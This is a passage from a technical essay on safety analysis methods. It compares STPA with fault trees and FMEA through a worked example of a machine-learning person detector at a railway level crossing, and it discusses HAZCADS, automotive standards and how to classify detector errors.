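In the second step, the analyst draws the controllers with the highest authority at the top. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. This table describes the diagram for the crossing:

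| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Railway management | Conditions of approval | Safety reports, accident reports |
| Railway management | Model team | Targets, budget, permission to release | Test results |
| Railway management | Dispatcher | Procedures, training, workload | Incident reports, complaints about false alerts |
| Model team | Detection system | New models, threshold, tracking rule | Recorded images, error counts |
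| Dispatcher | Train driver | Stop order, order to proceed | Driver's replies, train position |
| Train driver | Train | Braking, power | Speed, view of the track |

The dispatcher also receives alerts and a live picture from the detection system. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure does not imply that commands will be obeyed. The driver may not hear a stop order, and the dispatcher may not follow a procedure.

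To identify the necessary feedback, the analyst starts with each controller's responsibilities. The dispatcher has to stop trains for people on the track, so they need to know whether a person is there, where the train is, and whether it can still stop in time. The alert and the train's position help with the first two, but the table lists no feedback about how much time is left.

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure sometimes makes flaws obvious before any further analysis, and the table shows two more flaws at the crossing. The model team can change the threshold but has no channel to the dispatcher, who would notice the change only through the number of alerts. Management also gets much more feedback about false alerts than about missed people, because dispatchers complain about false alerts, while a missed person who steps off the track in time may go unrecorded. Management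 is therefore likely to press the model team to reduce false alerts, even if that means missing more people.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The controller might not give the command, might give it when it does harm, might give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or might stop it too soon or continue it for too long. The first four rows below apply these to the dispatcher's stop order. The last row concerns a command from the model team.

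| | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The dispatcher does not give the stop order while a person is on the track and a train is approaching. | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | The dispatcher gives the stop order when nobody is on the track. | H-2 |
| UCA-3 | The dispatcher gives the stop order after the train has passed the last point where it could brake in time, with a person on the track. | H-1 |
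| UCA-4 | The dispatcher withdraws the stop order while the person is still on the track. | H-1 |
| UCA-5 | The model team changes the threshold while dispatchers still rely on how the system behaved before. | H-1, H-2 |

Each entry names the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the real situation, not what the controller believes. In UCA-4, the dispatcher might withdraw the order because the tracker has lost the person, but that explanation belongs in the fourth step. The dispatcher could also withdraw the order after misreading the picture, and an entry that mentioned only the tracker would omit that cause.

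The wording of UCA-4 also depends on how the command works. If a stop order stays in force until the dispatcher cancels it, UCA-4 is a stop order that ends too soon. If the dispatcher instead gives a separate order to proceed, the same mistake is a proceed order given too early. The analyst should find the problem either way.

Leveson and Thomas say that their four types are provably complete, so every unsafe command fits one of them. An analyst may still miss a dangerous context, but Leveson and Thomas give prompts that help. For a command with a setting, such as an amount or a direction, they tell the analyst to consider values that are too low, too high or wrong. A stop order has to specify a train, so the same approach leads the analyst to consider a dispatcher who stops the wrong one.

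Existing safeguards do not remove an entry from the list. UCA-1 stays on it even if the railway adds the automatic stop order as a backup, because Leveson and Thomas want analysts to assume the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work. This keeps the railway from using the backup as an excuse to neglect the dispatcher. It also means the list does not show how much safety the backup adds.

### From unsafe actions to requirements

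The constraint derived from UCA-4 is that the dispatcher must not withdraw a stop order while a person is still on the track. Even a dispatcher who accepts this constraint cannot follow it without knowing that the person is still there. In the fourth step, the analyst investigates why a controller might act unsafely. Possible reasons include a breakdown, a bad procedure, an unsafe instruction from someone else, and a false belief. For a false belief, the analyst then looks for the feedback that produced it.

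In one loss scenario for UCA-4, the dispatcher has ordered a train to stop for a person on the crossing. A van waiting at the barrier rolls forward and hides the person from the camera. The tracker finds no match for several frames and drops the track, as its designers intended, and the alert disappears. The dispatcher sees the same thing on the screen as if the person had walked away, concludes that the crossing is clear, and tells the driver to proceed.

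Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem with an aircraft's automatic brakes. When the anti-skid system operates, the measured wheel speed can briefly fall to zero. The brake controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, even though the aircraft is still moving along the runway.

The crossing scenario leads to three requirements:

- The system must keep an alert active until it has tracked the person leaving the crossing or the dispatcher has confirmed that it is empty.
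- The screen must show "person left" and "track lost" differently.
- The dispatcher must check the live picture before withdrawing a stop order, and must keep the train stopped if anything blocks the view.

Under the first requirement, false alerts will also stay active until somebody clears them, so trains may wait longer unnecessarily, and dispatchers may start clearing alerts without checking them. The analyst should therefore return to the third step and examine the new command, "clear alert", in the same way as the stop order.

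In the scenario for UCA-5, dispatchers complain to management that the system keeps raising alerts about shadows, and management tells the model team to reduce them. The team raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 and sees false alerts fall, but nobody tells the dispatchers about the change. They see fewer alerts, conclude that the system has improved, and stop checking the live picture in bad weather. They now rely more on the system even though it misses more people. In Sandireddy's fire tests, the same threshold change made one detector miss about four times as many images.

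This scenario leads to requirements for people as well as software:

- The model team must measure misses as well as false alerts at any new threshold, including in fog and darkness, before using it at the crossing.
- Management must approve the change with both figures in front of it.
- Dispatchers must learn what has changed, and what they should now do differently, before the new threshold takes effect.

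Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing scenarios like these with lists of causes. A list containing "van blocks view", "track lost" and "alert disappears" would not show how these events combine to mislead the dispatcher. They say that considering causes one at a time essentially turns the exercise back into an FMEA.

Both scenarios depend on the analyst understanding how people behave. STPA leads the analyst to examine the dispatcher's beliefs but may not explain why someone stops checking a picture after three quiet weeks. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, says that STPA could benefit from more guidance on how people contribute to accidents. Montes adds more detailed questions about how a controller detects and interprets information, and about pressures from the surrounding organisation.

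STPA can produce too many results to pursue in practice. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed flights by electric vertical take-off aircraft, using a route between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome. They worked with the UK aviation regulator, operators, manufacturers and helicopter pilots. They found 317 unsafe control actions, more than they thought they could pursue, so they took only the 110 with the highest priority into STPA's fourth step. From those they derived 377 causal factors and 432 requirements, and they reduced the requirements to 124 distinct high-priority ones. Of these, 56 concerned gaps in existing aviation regulations, policies or procedures.

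The 56 gaps show that an STPA can produce findings a regulator could use, although Elizebeth and colleagues did not check whether another method would have found the same gaps on the same flights. Their ranking method combined the severity of the loss, the controller's place in the hierarchy and expert scores for five factors, including likelihood and detectability. FMEA teams score the same three things: severity, likelihood and detectability. STPA provides no probabilities for setting priorities, so a team with hundreds of results may have to bring back some of the judgments that made FMEA scores unreliable.

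### The timing case

Lateness is the subject of UCA-3. Suppose a train approaches the crossing at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and can brake at 0.9 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

30² / (2 × 0.9) = 500 metres

A person steps onto the track when the train is 1,100 metres away. The train will reach its last braking point after another 600 metres. At 30 metres per second, that gives the chain 600 / 30 = 20 seconds to detect the person and apply the brakes.

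The railway allows 3 seconds for the tracker to confirm the person, 12 seconds for the dispatcher to review the alert, and 7 seconds to transmit the order. Each stage takes exactly its limit, so every stage meets its requirement, but the total is 22 seconds. The train is 440 metres from the crossing when it starts to brake. It reaches the person at about 10 metres per second (37 km/h) and stops 60 metres further on.

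Leveson makes the same point in *Engineering a Safer World* with the example of a driver who hits the car in front because he brakes too late, even though the brakes have not failed.

A sceptical engineer could reply that this problem hardly needs a new theory of accidents. Engineers routinely draw up timing budgets, which divide the total time available among the stages, and adding 3, 12 and 7 would reveal the problem. A fault tree whose top event is "no stop order in time for the train to stop before the crossing" should also lead an analyst to ask how long each stage takes. A reader commenting on an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication on AI alignment whose author enjoyed Leveson's book, makes a similar complaint about the book as a whole. The reader suggests that her criticisms may be fair only for very outdated practices, and finds the general concepts of the conventional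 and new techniques quite similar.

This reply succeeds against the timing case. The example shows that meeting every stage's requirement is not enough, but competent engineers knew that before STPA. STPA adds a routine for asking about lateness with every command, even those that nobody has put in a timing budget.

Management's decision on the speed limit is one such command. If management raises the limit by 10%, to 33 metres per second, the stopping distance grows to 605 metres. The train then reaches its last braking point after 495 metres, or 15 seconds. The increase removes a quarter of the available time, even though nobody has changed the detection chain. An STPA analyst would list "management raises the speed limit while the alert system's time limits are based on the old speed" as an unsafe control action. A good timing budget would also include the speed it is based on, but somebody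 would have to remember to check it when the timetable changed.

The automatic backup from the fault tree would not leave a comfortable margin either. If it sends a stop order 10 seconds after an alert, and that order also takes 7 seconds to arrive, the total is exactly 20 seconds. Any delay before the driver reacts would be too much, unless the 7 seconds already include it. The railway needs to set a limit for the whole sequence, with some time to spare, before it sets limits for the stages. Shortening the dispatcher's review to gain that spare time could lead to more unnecessary stops (UCA-2).

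### Is the alert feedback or a command?

None of the five unsafe control actions in the table is a missed detection, because the analysis treats the alert as feedback.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish commands from feedback by purpose and authority. A temperature sensor's reading may cause a controller to turn on a fan, and a pilot who declares an emergency may cause air traffic controllers to respond, but neither the sensor nor the pilot has authority over the controller that responds. The detection system has no authority over the dispatcher, so by this standard its alerts are feedback. A missed person first appears in the fourth step of STPA, as one reason the dispatcher might believe that the track is clear.

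Leveson and Thomas say that confusing commands with feedback usually makes little difference. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, the third step will not cover what happens when it is missing or late, but the fourth step will. This works only if the team completes the fourth step, and Elizebeth and colleagues left 207 of their 317 unsafe control actions out of it. At the crossing, a team short of time would probably keep UCA-1, since it can lead to a death, and so would still examine missed people. It might drop UCA-2, and with it the causes of false alerts. False alerts are a major reason why a dispatcher might ignore a true one, so the team would have to rediscover them while investigating UCA-1.

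The analyst can instead treat "raise alert" as a command from the detection system. The third step then produces four more entries:

- The system does not raise an alert while a person is on the track.
- It raises an alert when nobody is there.
- It raises an alert too late for the dispatcher to review it and stop the train.
- It withdraws an alert while the person is still there.

This reveals the detector's errors earlier, and each entry becomes a constraint that the model team can test. Because the lost track has its own entry, the team is less likely to focus on single-frame misses and forget how long alerts last.

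However, placing the detection system above the dispatcher gives a less accurate picture of who is in charge. It could encourage the analyst to treat the dispatcher as someone who merely carries out the system's orders, when the railway employs a dispatcher to judge whether an alert is true. The list also gets longer without always covering more. For example, a withdrawn alert and a withdrawn stop order are now separate entries, but the scenario with the van explains both.

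If the system can send a stop order when the dispatcher does not respond, it is a controller for that order. Its process model is the tracker's list of confirmed people, which can be wrong just as the dispatcher's beliefs can. The system still provides feedback to the dispatcher during the first ten seconds.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can also be the thing under control. People train and monitor it, and it may run exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. The model team has this relationship with the crossing's detector, so an analyst can leave the alert as feedback and add the team's commands, such as releasing a new model. One unsafe control action would then be "the model team releases a detector when its miss rate in fog is above the limit". This brings the detector's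 weaknesses into the third step and assigns them to the people who can correct them. Researchers have also extended STPA to training data and the internal workings of models. Treating the release as the command doesn't capture moment-to-moment errors, though. A detector can pass every release test and still lose track of a person behind a van, so the analyst would still have to find that problem in the fourth step.

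## The case for combining the two

An STPA of the level crossing can reveal that a dispatcher might withdraw a stop order while someone is still on the track, but not how much this adds to the risk. The crossing's fault tree gives a probability of 0.0112 for a missed stop order with the automatic backup in place, but that figure covers only the events the analysts thought to include, and they did not include a withdrawn order.

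Engineers who want to combine the methods argue that each suits a different task. In their view, analysts should use STPA to find the scenarios and requirements, and fault trees and FMEA to examine the parts and produce numbers where good data exist. With the lowered threshold, for example, an analyst using STPA would ask how dispatchers will behave after the change. The railway would then measure how often they respond, and the analyst would use the fault tree to calculate how much the new figure adds to the overall risk.

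This position has its clearest support in nuclear engineering. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body, sponsored a comparison of hazard analysis methods for digital control systems. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) reports that EPRI found no single method sufficient, although STPA and fault trees each did well against its criteria. Weglian, Riley and Gibson (2023), in *Integrating Fault Tree Analysis with System Theoretic Process Analysis*, also judge that a combination is probably best and that this pair shows the most potential. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, assesses risk by asking what can go wrong, what the consequences are and how likely it is, and it lists help with the first question as a potential benefit of STPA. In the car industry, VDA says combining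 methods is often the best approach.

Some of these judgments come from people with ties to the combined procedure. Williams and Clark worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which developed the procedure with EPRI's sponsorship. Gibson presented it for EPRI in the slides *Risk informed design* (2022).

### HAZCADS

The procedure is called HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems). Williams and Clark describe six steps:

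1. The team gathers the plant's design documents and hazard data.
2. It draws the control structure on top of the plant's piping diagram and digital network map, which engineers usually draw separately.
3. It lists the hazardous control actions, which is the procedure's name for unsafe control actions.
4. It draws an ordinary fault tree for the unwanted event. This can happen in parallel with steps 2 and 3.
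5. It inserts the hazardous control actions into the fault tree as undeveloped events, meaning events whose causes still need investigation.
6. It works out the cut sets with the usual algebra and sorts them by whether they contain equipment failures, hazardous control actions or both.

STPA supplies unsafe control actions for the fault tree. The tree's cut sets then show which of those actions can cause the unwanted event alone and which can cause it only in combination with other events. The team can trace each action back to a controller in the control structure.

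Williams and Clark combined the two methods to analyze an invented but realistic feedwater system, which cools a reactor through two steam generators. The top event was the loss of both generators. An ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, while the combined tree had 256. Of these, 36 contained only equipment failures and matched the original cut sets. Another 120 mixed equipment failures with hazardous control actions, and the remaining 100 contained only hazardous control actions, so both generators could be lost without any equipment failing.

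The increase from 36 to 256 cut sets is weak evidence that the combination works, because adding events to a tree usually adds cut sets. The plant was also invented, so nobody could compare the 220 new cut sets with its operating record. The finding that 8 of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set is more useful, because it would let the plant concentrate its security work on the other 10, at least for this top event. *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with STPA-Informed Fault Trees* recommends sorting cut sets in the same way to plan protection against cyberattacks.

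HAZCADS delivers only part of what supporters of combining the methods hope for. The combined cut sets show which combinations are dangerous, but Williams and Clark assess them qualitatively and do not try to estimate how likely they are.

### A withdrawn order in the crossing's fault tree

The same procedure would change the top event of the crossing's fault tree, which was "no stop order in time for the train to stop before the crossing". That definition leaves out the case where a dispatcher gives the order in time and then withdraws it. Before adding any events to the tree, the analyst would have to rewrite the top event as something like "no stop order in force for long enough to stop the train before the crossing".

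The withdrawn order, UCA-4 in the STPA, can then go directly below the top event, under an OR gate. It is a minimal cut set by itself, even with the automatic backup, because the backup sends a stop order only if the dispatcher has not responded within ten seconds, and in this case the dispatcher has responded.

HAZCADS would stop there, but a railway with good records of withdrawn orders could go further. Suppose dispatchers wrongly withdraw the order on 1 in 100 of the occasions that matter (another invented figure). The probability of the top event then rises from 0.0112 to about 0.021. Withdrawn orders alone would use up the railway's limit of 0.01, so even a perfect detector and tracker could not bring the probability below it.

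Combining the methods gives the railway a reason to fix the screen first, which is probably the best argument for using both. The fault tree alone had suggested improving the tracker. STPA would have produced the requirement that the screen distinguish "person left" from "track lost", but only as one of many requirements.

### Joining STPA to risk ratings and FMEA

Car makers already rate hazards through hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). A team rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the harm could happen (exposure), and how well the driver or others could avoid it (controllability). The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest.

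Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), engineers at the car maker BYD, combine HARA with STPA in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*. They first group the vehicle's functions by what they control, such as steering or energy. They then define hazards for the whole vehicle, draw a control structure and list unsafe control actions. Finally, they give each unsafe control action the three HARA ratings and use the ratings to select which ones go on to causal analysis.

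None of the three ratings depends on how often the software goes wrong, so a team can rate an unsafe control action without a failure rate, which it may be unable to get. At the crossing, the missing stop order (UCA-1) would get a high severity rating, and the unnecessary stop (UCA-2) a lower one. The model team's change of threshold (UCA-5) is harder to rate because it harms nobody directly and its severity depends on what the detector and the dispatchers do in the following weeks. A team that rated it before investigating its causes might well drop it.

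Zhong and colleagues don't include FMEA, although their own comparison gives a reason to. They rate FMEA excellent and STPA medium for component reliability, but FMEA poor and STPA excellent for interactions between components. These ratings are their judgments, but if they are roughly right, a team that replaced FMEA with STPA would analyze component reliability less well.

VDA recommends combining STPA and FMEA. It says that STPA results can supplement an FMEA, and that a team that wants a numerical rating, such as a risk priority number, has to apply FMEA as well. Its worked examples don't show how to pass results between the two methods, but the crossing suggests a way.

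The requirement for the screen to distinguish "person left" from "track lost" adds a function to the FMEA. One failure mode of that function is showing "person left" when the tracker has merely lost the person. The team can then look for causes, such as a software defect or a delayed message, and for controls that would catch them.

FMEA results can also inform STPA. An FMEA row for the camera might list a frozen picture as a failure mode. The STPA analyst could use that to build a scenario in which the dispatcher follows the rule and checks the live picture before withdrawing the stop order, but sees the empty crossing as it was two minutes ago. The railway could then add a running clock to the picture and hide the picture if the clock stops.

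### What standards and guides ask for

Standards for road vehicles and aircraft give component methods a more secure place than STPA.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including malfunctions in how these systems interact. It explicitly excludes their nominal performance, meaning how well they perform when nothing malfunctions. ISO (2018) is the current edition of Part 9, which covers safety analyses. VDA reads the standard as requiring a fault tree at system level and a safety analysis of the software architecture for the higher integrity levels (B, C and D). Elsewhere VDA describes the standard more broadly, as specifying both deductive analysis, which works back from a failure to its causes, and inductive analysis, which works forward from causes to effects. Fault trees are the usual example of the first and FMEA of the second.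 If the standard requires a fault tree, a company can only add STPA to it, whereas a requirement for some kind of deductive analysis would let the company at least propose STPA instead.

The next edition could change this, but it is not finished. On 14 October 2026, ISO is due to open a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes. Part 9 was at an earlier stage on 3 March, when ISO closed comments on a working draft.

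ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers unsafe behaviour that occurs without a malfunction, such as a system misreading its sensor data. It discusses STPA in an informative annex, as guidance rather than a requirement. VDA points out that ISO 21448 has no method for ranking risks and gives no specific countermeasures, so its users also need other procedures, such as FMEA.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and includes a clause on the safety analysis of AI systems. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. SAE J3187 is a recommended practice for carrying out STPA, but it does not require companies to use the method. For civil aircraft, the 2023 guidelines ARP4761A include fault trees and FMEA among their safety assessment methods, but not STPA. An aircraft maker can still use STPA to find requirements,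 but normally in addition to the assessment in the guidelines.

VDA's November 2025 volume gives somewhat inconsistent advice on choosing a method. It rates STPA and FMEA as suitable for software, and fault trees as applicable only to a limited extent. But its flowchart for projects that affect safety omits STPA, probably because the flowchart follows VDA's reading of ISO 26262. The flowchart starts with an FMEA, adds a fault tree and a software safety analysis at the higher integrity levels, and ends with a check that parts assumed to be independent really are. It does not specify a method for the software safety analysis, so a team could perhaps use STPA there.

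The volume is also a non-binding draft with an uncertain future. In November 2025, the association's quality management centre (VDA QMC, 2025) listed it as about to go out for public comment and expected the final version in the first quarter of 2026. By March 2026, the centre expected a draft for comment only in the second quarter of 2027 (VDA QMC, 2026). In June, it listed the project as still at the application stage, which it expected in the third quarter of 2026.

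### Double work

The obvious objection to combining the methods is that a team has to do two analyses. VDA says that an STPA takes much longer to document than a classical analysis, and that fault trees for software are also time-consuming. The combined tree for the feedwater system had seven times as many cut sets as the ordinary one, and each hazardous control action in it still needed a causal analysis.

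Supporters can reply that the two analyses share much of their preparation. Both need the same design documents and many of the same experts, and HAZCADS teams can do the early steps in parallel. The combined tree can also save work later by identifying components that don't contribute to the top event. VDA suggests grouping similar failure modes in an FMEA. For example, the driver, passenger and side airbags have different functions but equivalent signal paths, so a team can analyse them together. The railway could also limit its fault trees to the hazards for which it has a numerical target. These measures would reduce the extra work, though a small supplier might still find it too much.

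### Two vocabularies

An unsafe control action is not a basic event under another name. This table shows where each of the crossing's unsafe control actions would go in its fault tree:

| Unsafe control action | Place in the fault tree |
|---|---|
| UCA-1: no stop order | Overlaps with all the existing basic events, which are reasons why no order goes out |
| UCA-2: stop order with nobody on the track | None, because it needs a separate tree |
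| UCA-3: stop order too late | A new basic event |
| UCA-4: stop order withdrawn too soon | A new basic event, once the analyst has rewritten the top event |
| UCA-5: threshold changed while dispatchers rely on the old behaviour | None, because it changes the probabilities of existing events |

UCA-1 shows how combining the two methods carelessly can produce a wrong number. In the original tree, without the backup, the chance that no stop order goes out was 0.0597. If an analyst takes that figure from the railway's records and enters UCA-1 as a fifth basic event, the total rises to 0.116, although nothing has changed at the crossing. The analyst has counted every missing order twice, once as an unsafe control action and once through its causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn about this error when one event has two names, but it is harder to notice here because the names come from different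 methods.

The threshold change in UCA-5 cannot cause the top event by itself, so it should not be a cut set of one. The analyst can handle it like the fog in the earlier tree, with an AND gate that joins "threshold recently changed" to "dispatcher does not respond after a change".

Both problems have solutions, but the analyst has to decide whether each unsafe control action is the same as an existing event, includes several events, or makes one more likely. No general rule settles this, so a second person should check the decisions.

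### Scenarios that don't fit

A more serious danger is that a scenario is lost because the rules for building the fault tree exclude it. The fault tree handbook's ground rules advise against modelling errors of commission, such as withdrawing a stop order too soon. An analyst who followed those rules strictly would remove this event after identifying it with STPA.

HAZCADS protects against this by adding hazardous control actions as undeveloped events, which marks them as unfinished work. But each event records only the action. "Dispatcher withdraws the stop order" omits the van, the lost track and the alert that disappeared, which are what the railway has to fix. Leveson and Thomas similarly worry about turning scenarios into lists of separate causes.

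The other procedures also emphasize unsafe control actions over loss scenarios. Zhong and colleagues narrow the list of unsafe control actions before they investigate causes. VDA's four-step summary of STPA mentions loss scenarios among the results, but goes straight from unsafe control actions to requirements. Applied to the crossing, that shortcut would end the analysis at the constraint derived from UCA-4, which the dispatcher in the van scenario believed they were obeying.

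Supporters of HAZCADS can answer that the causal analysis happens in its companion procedures. Gibson describes HAZCADS and these procedures as together applying all four steps of STPA. That answer is fair if the plant carries out the companion procedures. For the railway, it would be safer to keep the scenarios in a separate list and link each fault tree event to the scenarios behind it. The team would close a scenario only when a requirement dealt with it, whether or not it appeared in the tree.

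A combined analysis could still omit missed detections. HAZCADS passes control actions from STPA to the fault tree, but the crossing's STPA treats an alert as feedback, so a failure to detect a person is not among those actions. The miss reaches the combined tree only if the analyst reclassifies the alert as a command or if the ordinary fault tree already includes the miss. The crossing's fault tree does include it, as "track not confirmed", because whoever drew it counted overlooking someone in fog as a component fault, even when the detector runs exactly as built.

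## Is a wrong detection a component failure?

Suppose a man kneels on the crossing to free a bicycle wheel stuck beside the rail, and the detector draws no box around him. The camera works and the software has no bug. The model runs as trained, but few of the training images showed anyone kneeling. In the crossing's fault tree, such a miss counts as a component fault, but a critic could object that no component has failed.

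Whether a wrong detection is a component failure depends on the detector's specification, and nobody can write down what every image of a person looks like. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers mostly use machine learning where they can't write a full specification, since a model can learn from examples instead.

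The railway could specify a rate, as Pai did for the aircraft's detector. But a detector that stays within that rate has not failed when it misses one image, even if the image shows a man in front of a train. A detector can also meet an overall rate while never finding people in a particular group. Suppose the railway requires the detector to find 95% of people, and 1 person in 100 at the crossing uses a wheelchair. A detector that finds 96% of everyone else and no wheelchair users finds 0.99 × 96% = 95.04% of people, so it meets the requirement.

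### Failure, error and functional insufficiency

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions, ties failure to a fault. FAME's *Failure* (2025), an entry in a vocabulary for automated transport that cites the standard, defines a failure as the permanent or temporary end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. The detector is intended to find people and stops doing so while the man kneels, so that part of the definition fits. A cracked chip is clearly a fault, but it is less clear whether a shortage of kneeling people in the training images is one if the team collected the dataset according to plan and nobody had thought of including them.

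The standard's definition of an error avoids this difficulty. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) quotes it as a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". If a man is on the track and the system's list of people is empty, the miss is an error even without a specification or a fault.

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, attributes them to functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may be in the specification, as when engineers choose a detection range too short for the roads where a car will drive, or in performance, as when a detector misses too many obstacles. It leads to a hazard only under a triggering condition, such as bad weather or an object that looks unusual. At the crossing, the insufficiency is the detector's weakness with kneeling people, and the triggering condition is someone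 kneeling there.

An engineer can still assign an insufficiency to a single part. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which analyses path-planning software for cars, describes how ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), allows a supplier to do this before knowing the whole vehicle. The supplier documents how it assumes customers will use the part, the part's insufficiencies, what triggers them and how often they may occur. A firm that sells one detector to several railways could do the same for insufficiencies in detecting kneeling people.

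The main change is that the analyst has to know where the detector will be used. An engineer can find a cracked chip on a workbench without knowing where the camera will be installed, but an analyst has to know who uses the crossing to judge whether poor detection of wheelchair users matters there.

### Hazards from parts rated non-critical

Under ISO 26262, a part whose hazards all rate low is labeled QM (quality management) instead of being given an integrity level from A to D. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), writing about learned perception in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, argue that some engineers wrongly take this label to mean that a part can't cause a hazard.

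Their example is a car that allows hands-off driving on motorways and uses perception software to check whether it is on one. On a similar road nearby, the software wrongly reports a motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then leaves its lane and hits something. The failure analysis rates this 2 out of 3 for severity, 2 out of 4 for exposure and 2 out of 3 for controllability, which results in QM. It also notes that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. As Abbaspour and colleagues apply ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability require further risk assessment, however rarely the situation arises.

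This is a good argument against ignoring QM parts. A railway could make the same mistake by treating the crossing's detector as a mere aid because the dispatcher is responsible for stopping trains. But the example is weaker evidence that failure analysis overlooks hazards, because its failure analysis did list the unintended activation, with the same severity and controllability as the ISO 21448 analysis. It just gave nobody a reason to act on it. Abbaspour and colleagues also assume, for the sake of the example, that the remaining risk is too high, so they don't show that the feature is dangerous in practice.

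Their proposed requirements also leave unclear what counts as one error. The software must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score leads to a classification, five per second makes 180,000 in ten hours, and a 1% error rate allows 1,800 errors. The two limits agree only if all 1,800 count as one six-minute mistake. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept, but a real team would have to settle how to count errors.

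### One missed frame and many

Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyse patterns of errors over time. A car that misses an obstacle in one frame can brake slightly harder afterwards, but it will crash if it keeps missing the obstacle. They start from the vehicle's hazardous behaviour and work backwards to the least that would have to go wrong in each part to cause it. They then use the resulting error patterns as events in a fault tree.

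The same reasoning applies to the crossing. In the timing example, the automatic backup left the tracker 3 seconds to confirm the person, which is 15 frames if the camera takes five frames a second. The hazardous pattern is any run of 15 frames in which no five successive frames contain three detections.

The pattern of misses matters more than their number, as two hypothetical detectors show. The dangerous one detects the person in the first and third of every five frames, or 6 of 15 frames in total, but the tracker never confirms the person because no five consecutive frames contain more than two detections. The other detects the person in only the last 3 frames, half as many, but the tracker confirms the person just in time.

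An event defined this way can go into the crossing's fault tree whether or not anyone calls it a failure. It also gives the model team something definite to test. But the definition describes only how the detector goes wrong, and the railway also has to find out why.

### Treating training as the process that fails

In *The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) look for the causes of a model's errors in how a team builds it. They adapt process FMEA, which manufacturers use to work out how each step of production could go wrong, and apply it to the steps of training a model.

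The method divides this work into eleven steps. The team requests data, collects it, brings it into one place, validates it and preprocesses it. It then trains, tunes and analyses the model, deploys it, validates it again and studies feedback from its use. For each step, the paper lists three to six possible failures with suggested remedies. For example, if data collection takes too long, the model may learn from images of the wrong season, so the data request should specify when and where to collect. The template keeps FMEA's three scores and the risk priority number, so that number's weaknesses remain.

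Suppose the crossing's training labels leave out people in wheelchairs. None of the eleven steps is labelling. The paper mentions cleaning up labels under preprocessing, so the row probably belongs there. The entries and scores here are invented:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient preprocessing: wheelchair users have no labels |
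| Cause | The labelling instructions describe a person as someone standing or walking |
| Effect | The detector learns to treat wheelchair users as background, so no alert goes out and a train may hit one |
| Current controls | Standard data cleaning, and a miss rate measured on labelled test images |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 9, 5, 9 |
| Risk priority number | 405 |
| Recommended action | Correct the instructions and relabel the images; have other people label the test images from separate instructions; report the miss rate for wheelchair users by itself |
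| Owner | Head of data at the supplier |

The detection score is high because wheelchair users are unlabelled in the test images, as they are in the training images. The test therefore counts a missed wheelchair user as correct and a detected one as a false alert, so the detector's test result improves as it misses more of them. If the recommended action reduced occurrence to 2 and detection to 3, the risk priority number would fall to 54.

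Schmitt and colleagues warn against validating a model on test data that depend on the training data, and recommend an independent set. But a team could follow this advice by collecting new images and still label them using the old instructions.

The row also helps the team avoid a plausible but harmful fix. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a recording of an online event in June 2025, one of the paper's co-authors said that safety analyses sometimes end by recommending better training data when the cause may be a systematic labelling error. (Torc is the self-driving vehicle company where most of the co-authors work.) At the crossing, a team that blamed insufficient data would collect more pictures of wheelchair users. If it labelled them under the same instructions, the detector would be trained on more examples of wheelchair users marked as background.

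There is still little evidence for the method. The paper leaves a proof of concept to future work. At the event, Torc's speakers called the work conceptual, although the company had spent several months trying it on a model. They also said that the method doesn't replace hazard analysis and is no "silver bullet" for dangers nobody has thought of. For example, the template contains a general entry for incomplete data, but somebody on the team has to realize that the data might lack wheelchairs.

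### Adding deficiencies to the fault tree

Siemens engineers have extended the fault tree to cover parts that work as built but not well enough. They started from the component fault tree, which *ArChes* (2021) describes. In this method, each part has its own small tree showing which failures can arrive at its inputs, arise inside it and leave through its outputs. Analysts connect the small trees the way the parts are connected. The result is as expressive as an ordinary fault tree, and analysts can convert it into one.

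Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, adds an event called a deficiency, which combines an insufficiency with its triggering condition. With this addition, the diagram becomes a component fault and deficiency tree. The crossing's detector might have this one:

- Person not detected, because
  - no image arrives from the camera (input failure), OR
  - the processor stops (basic event), OR
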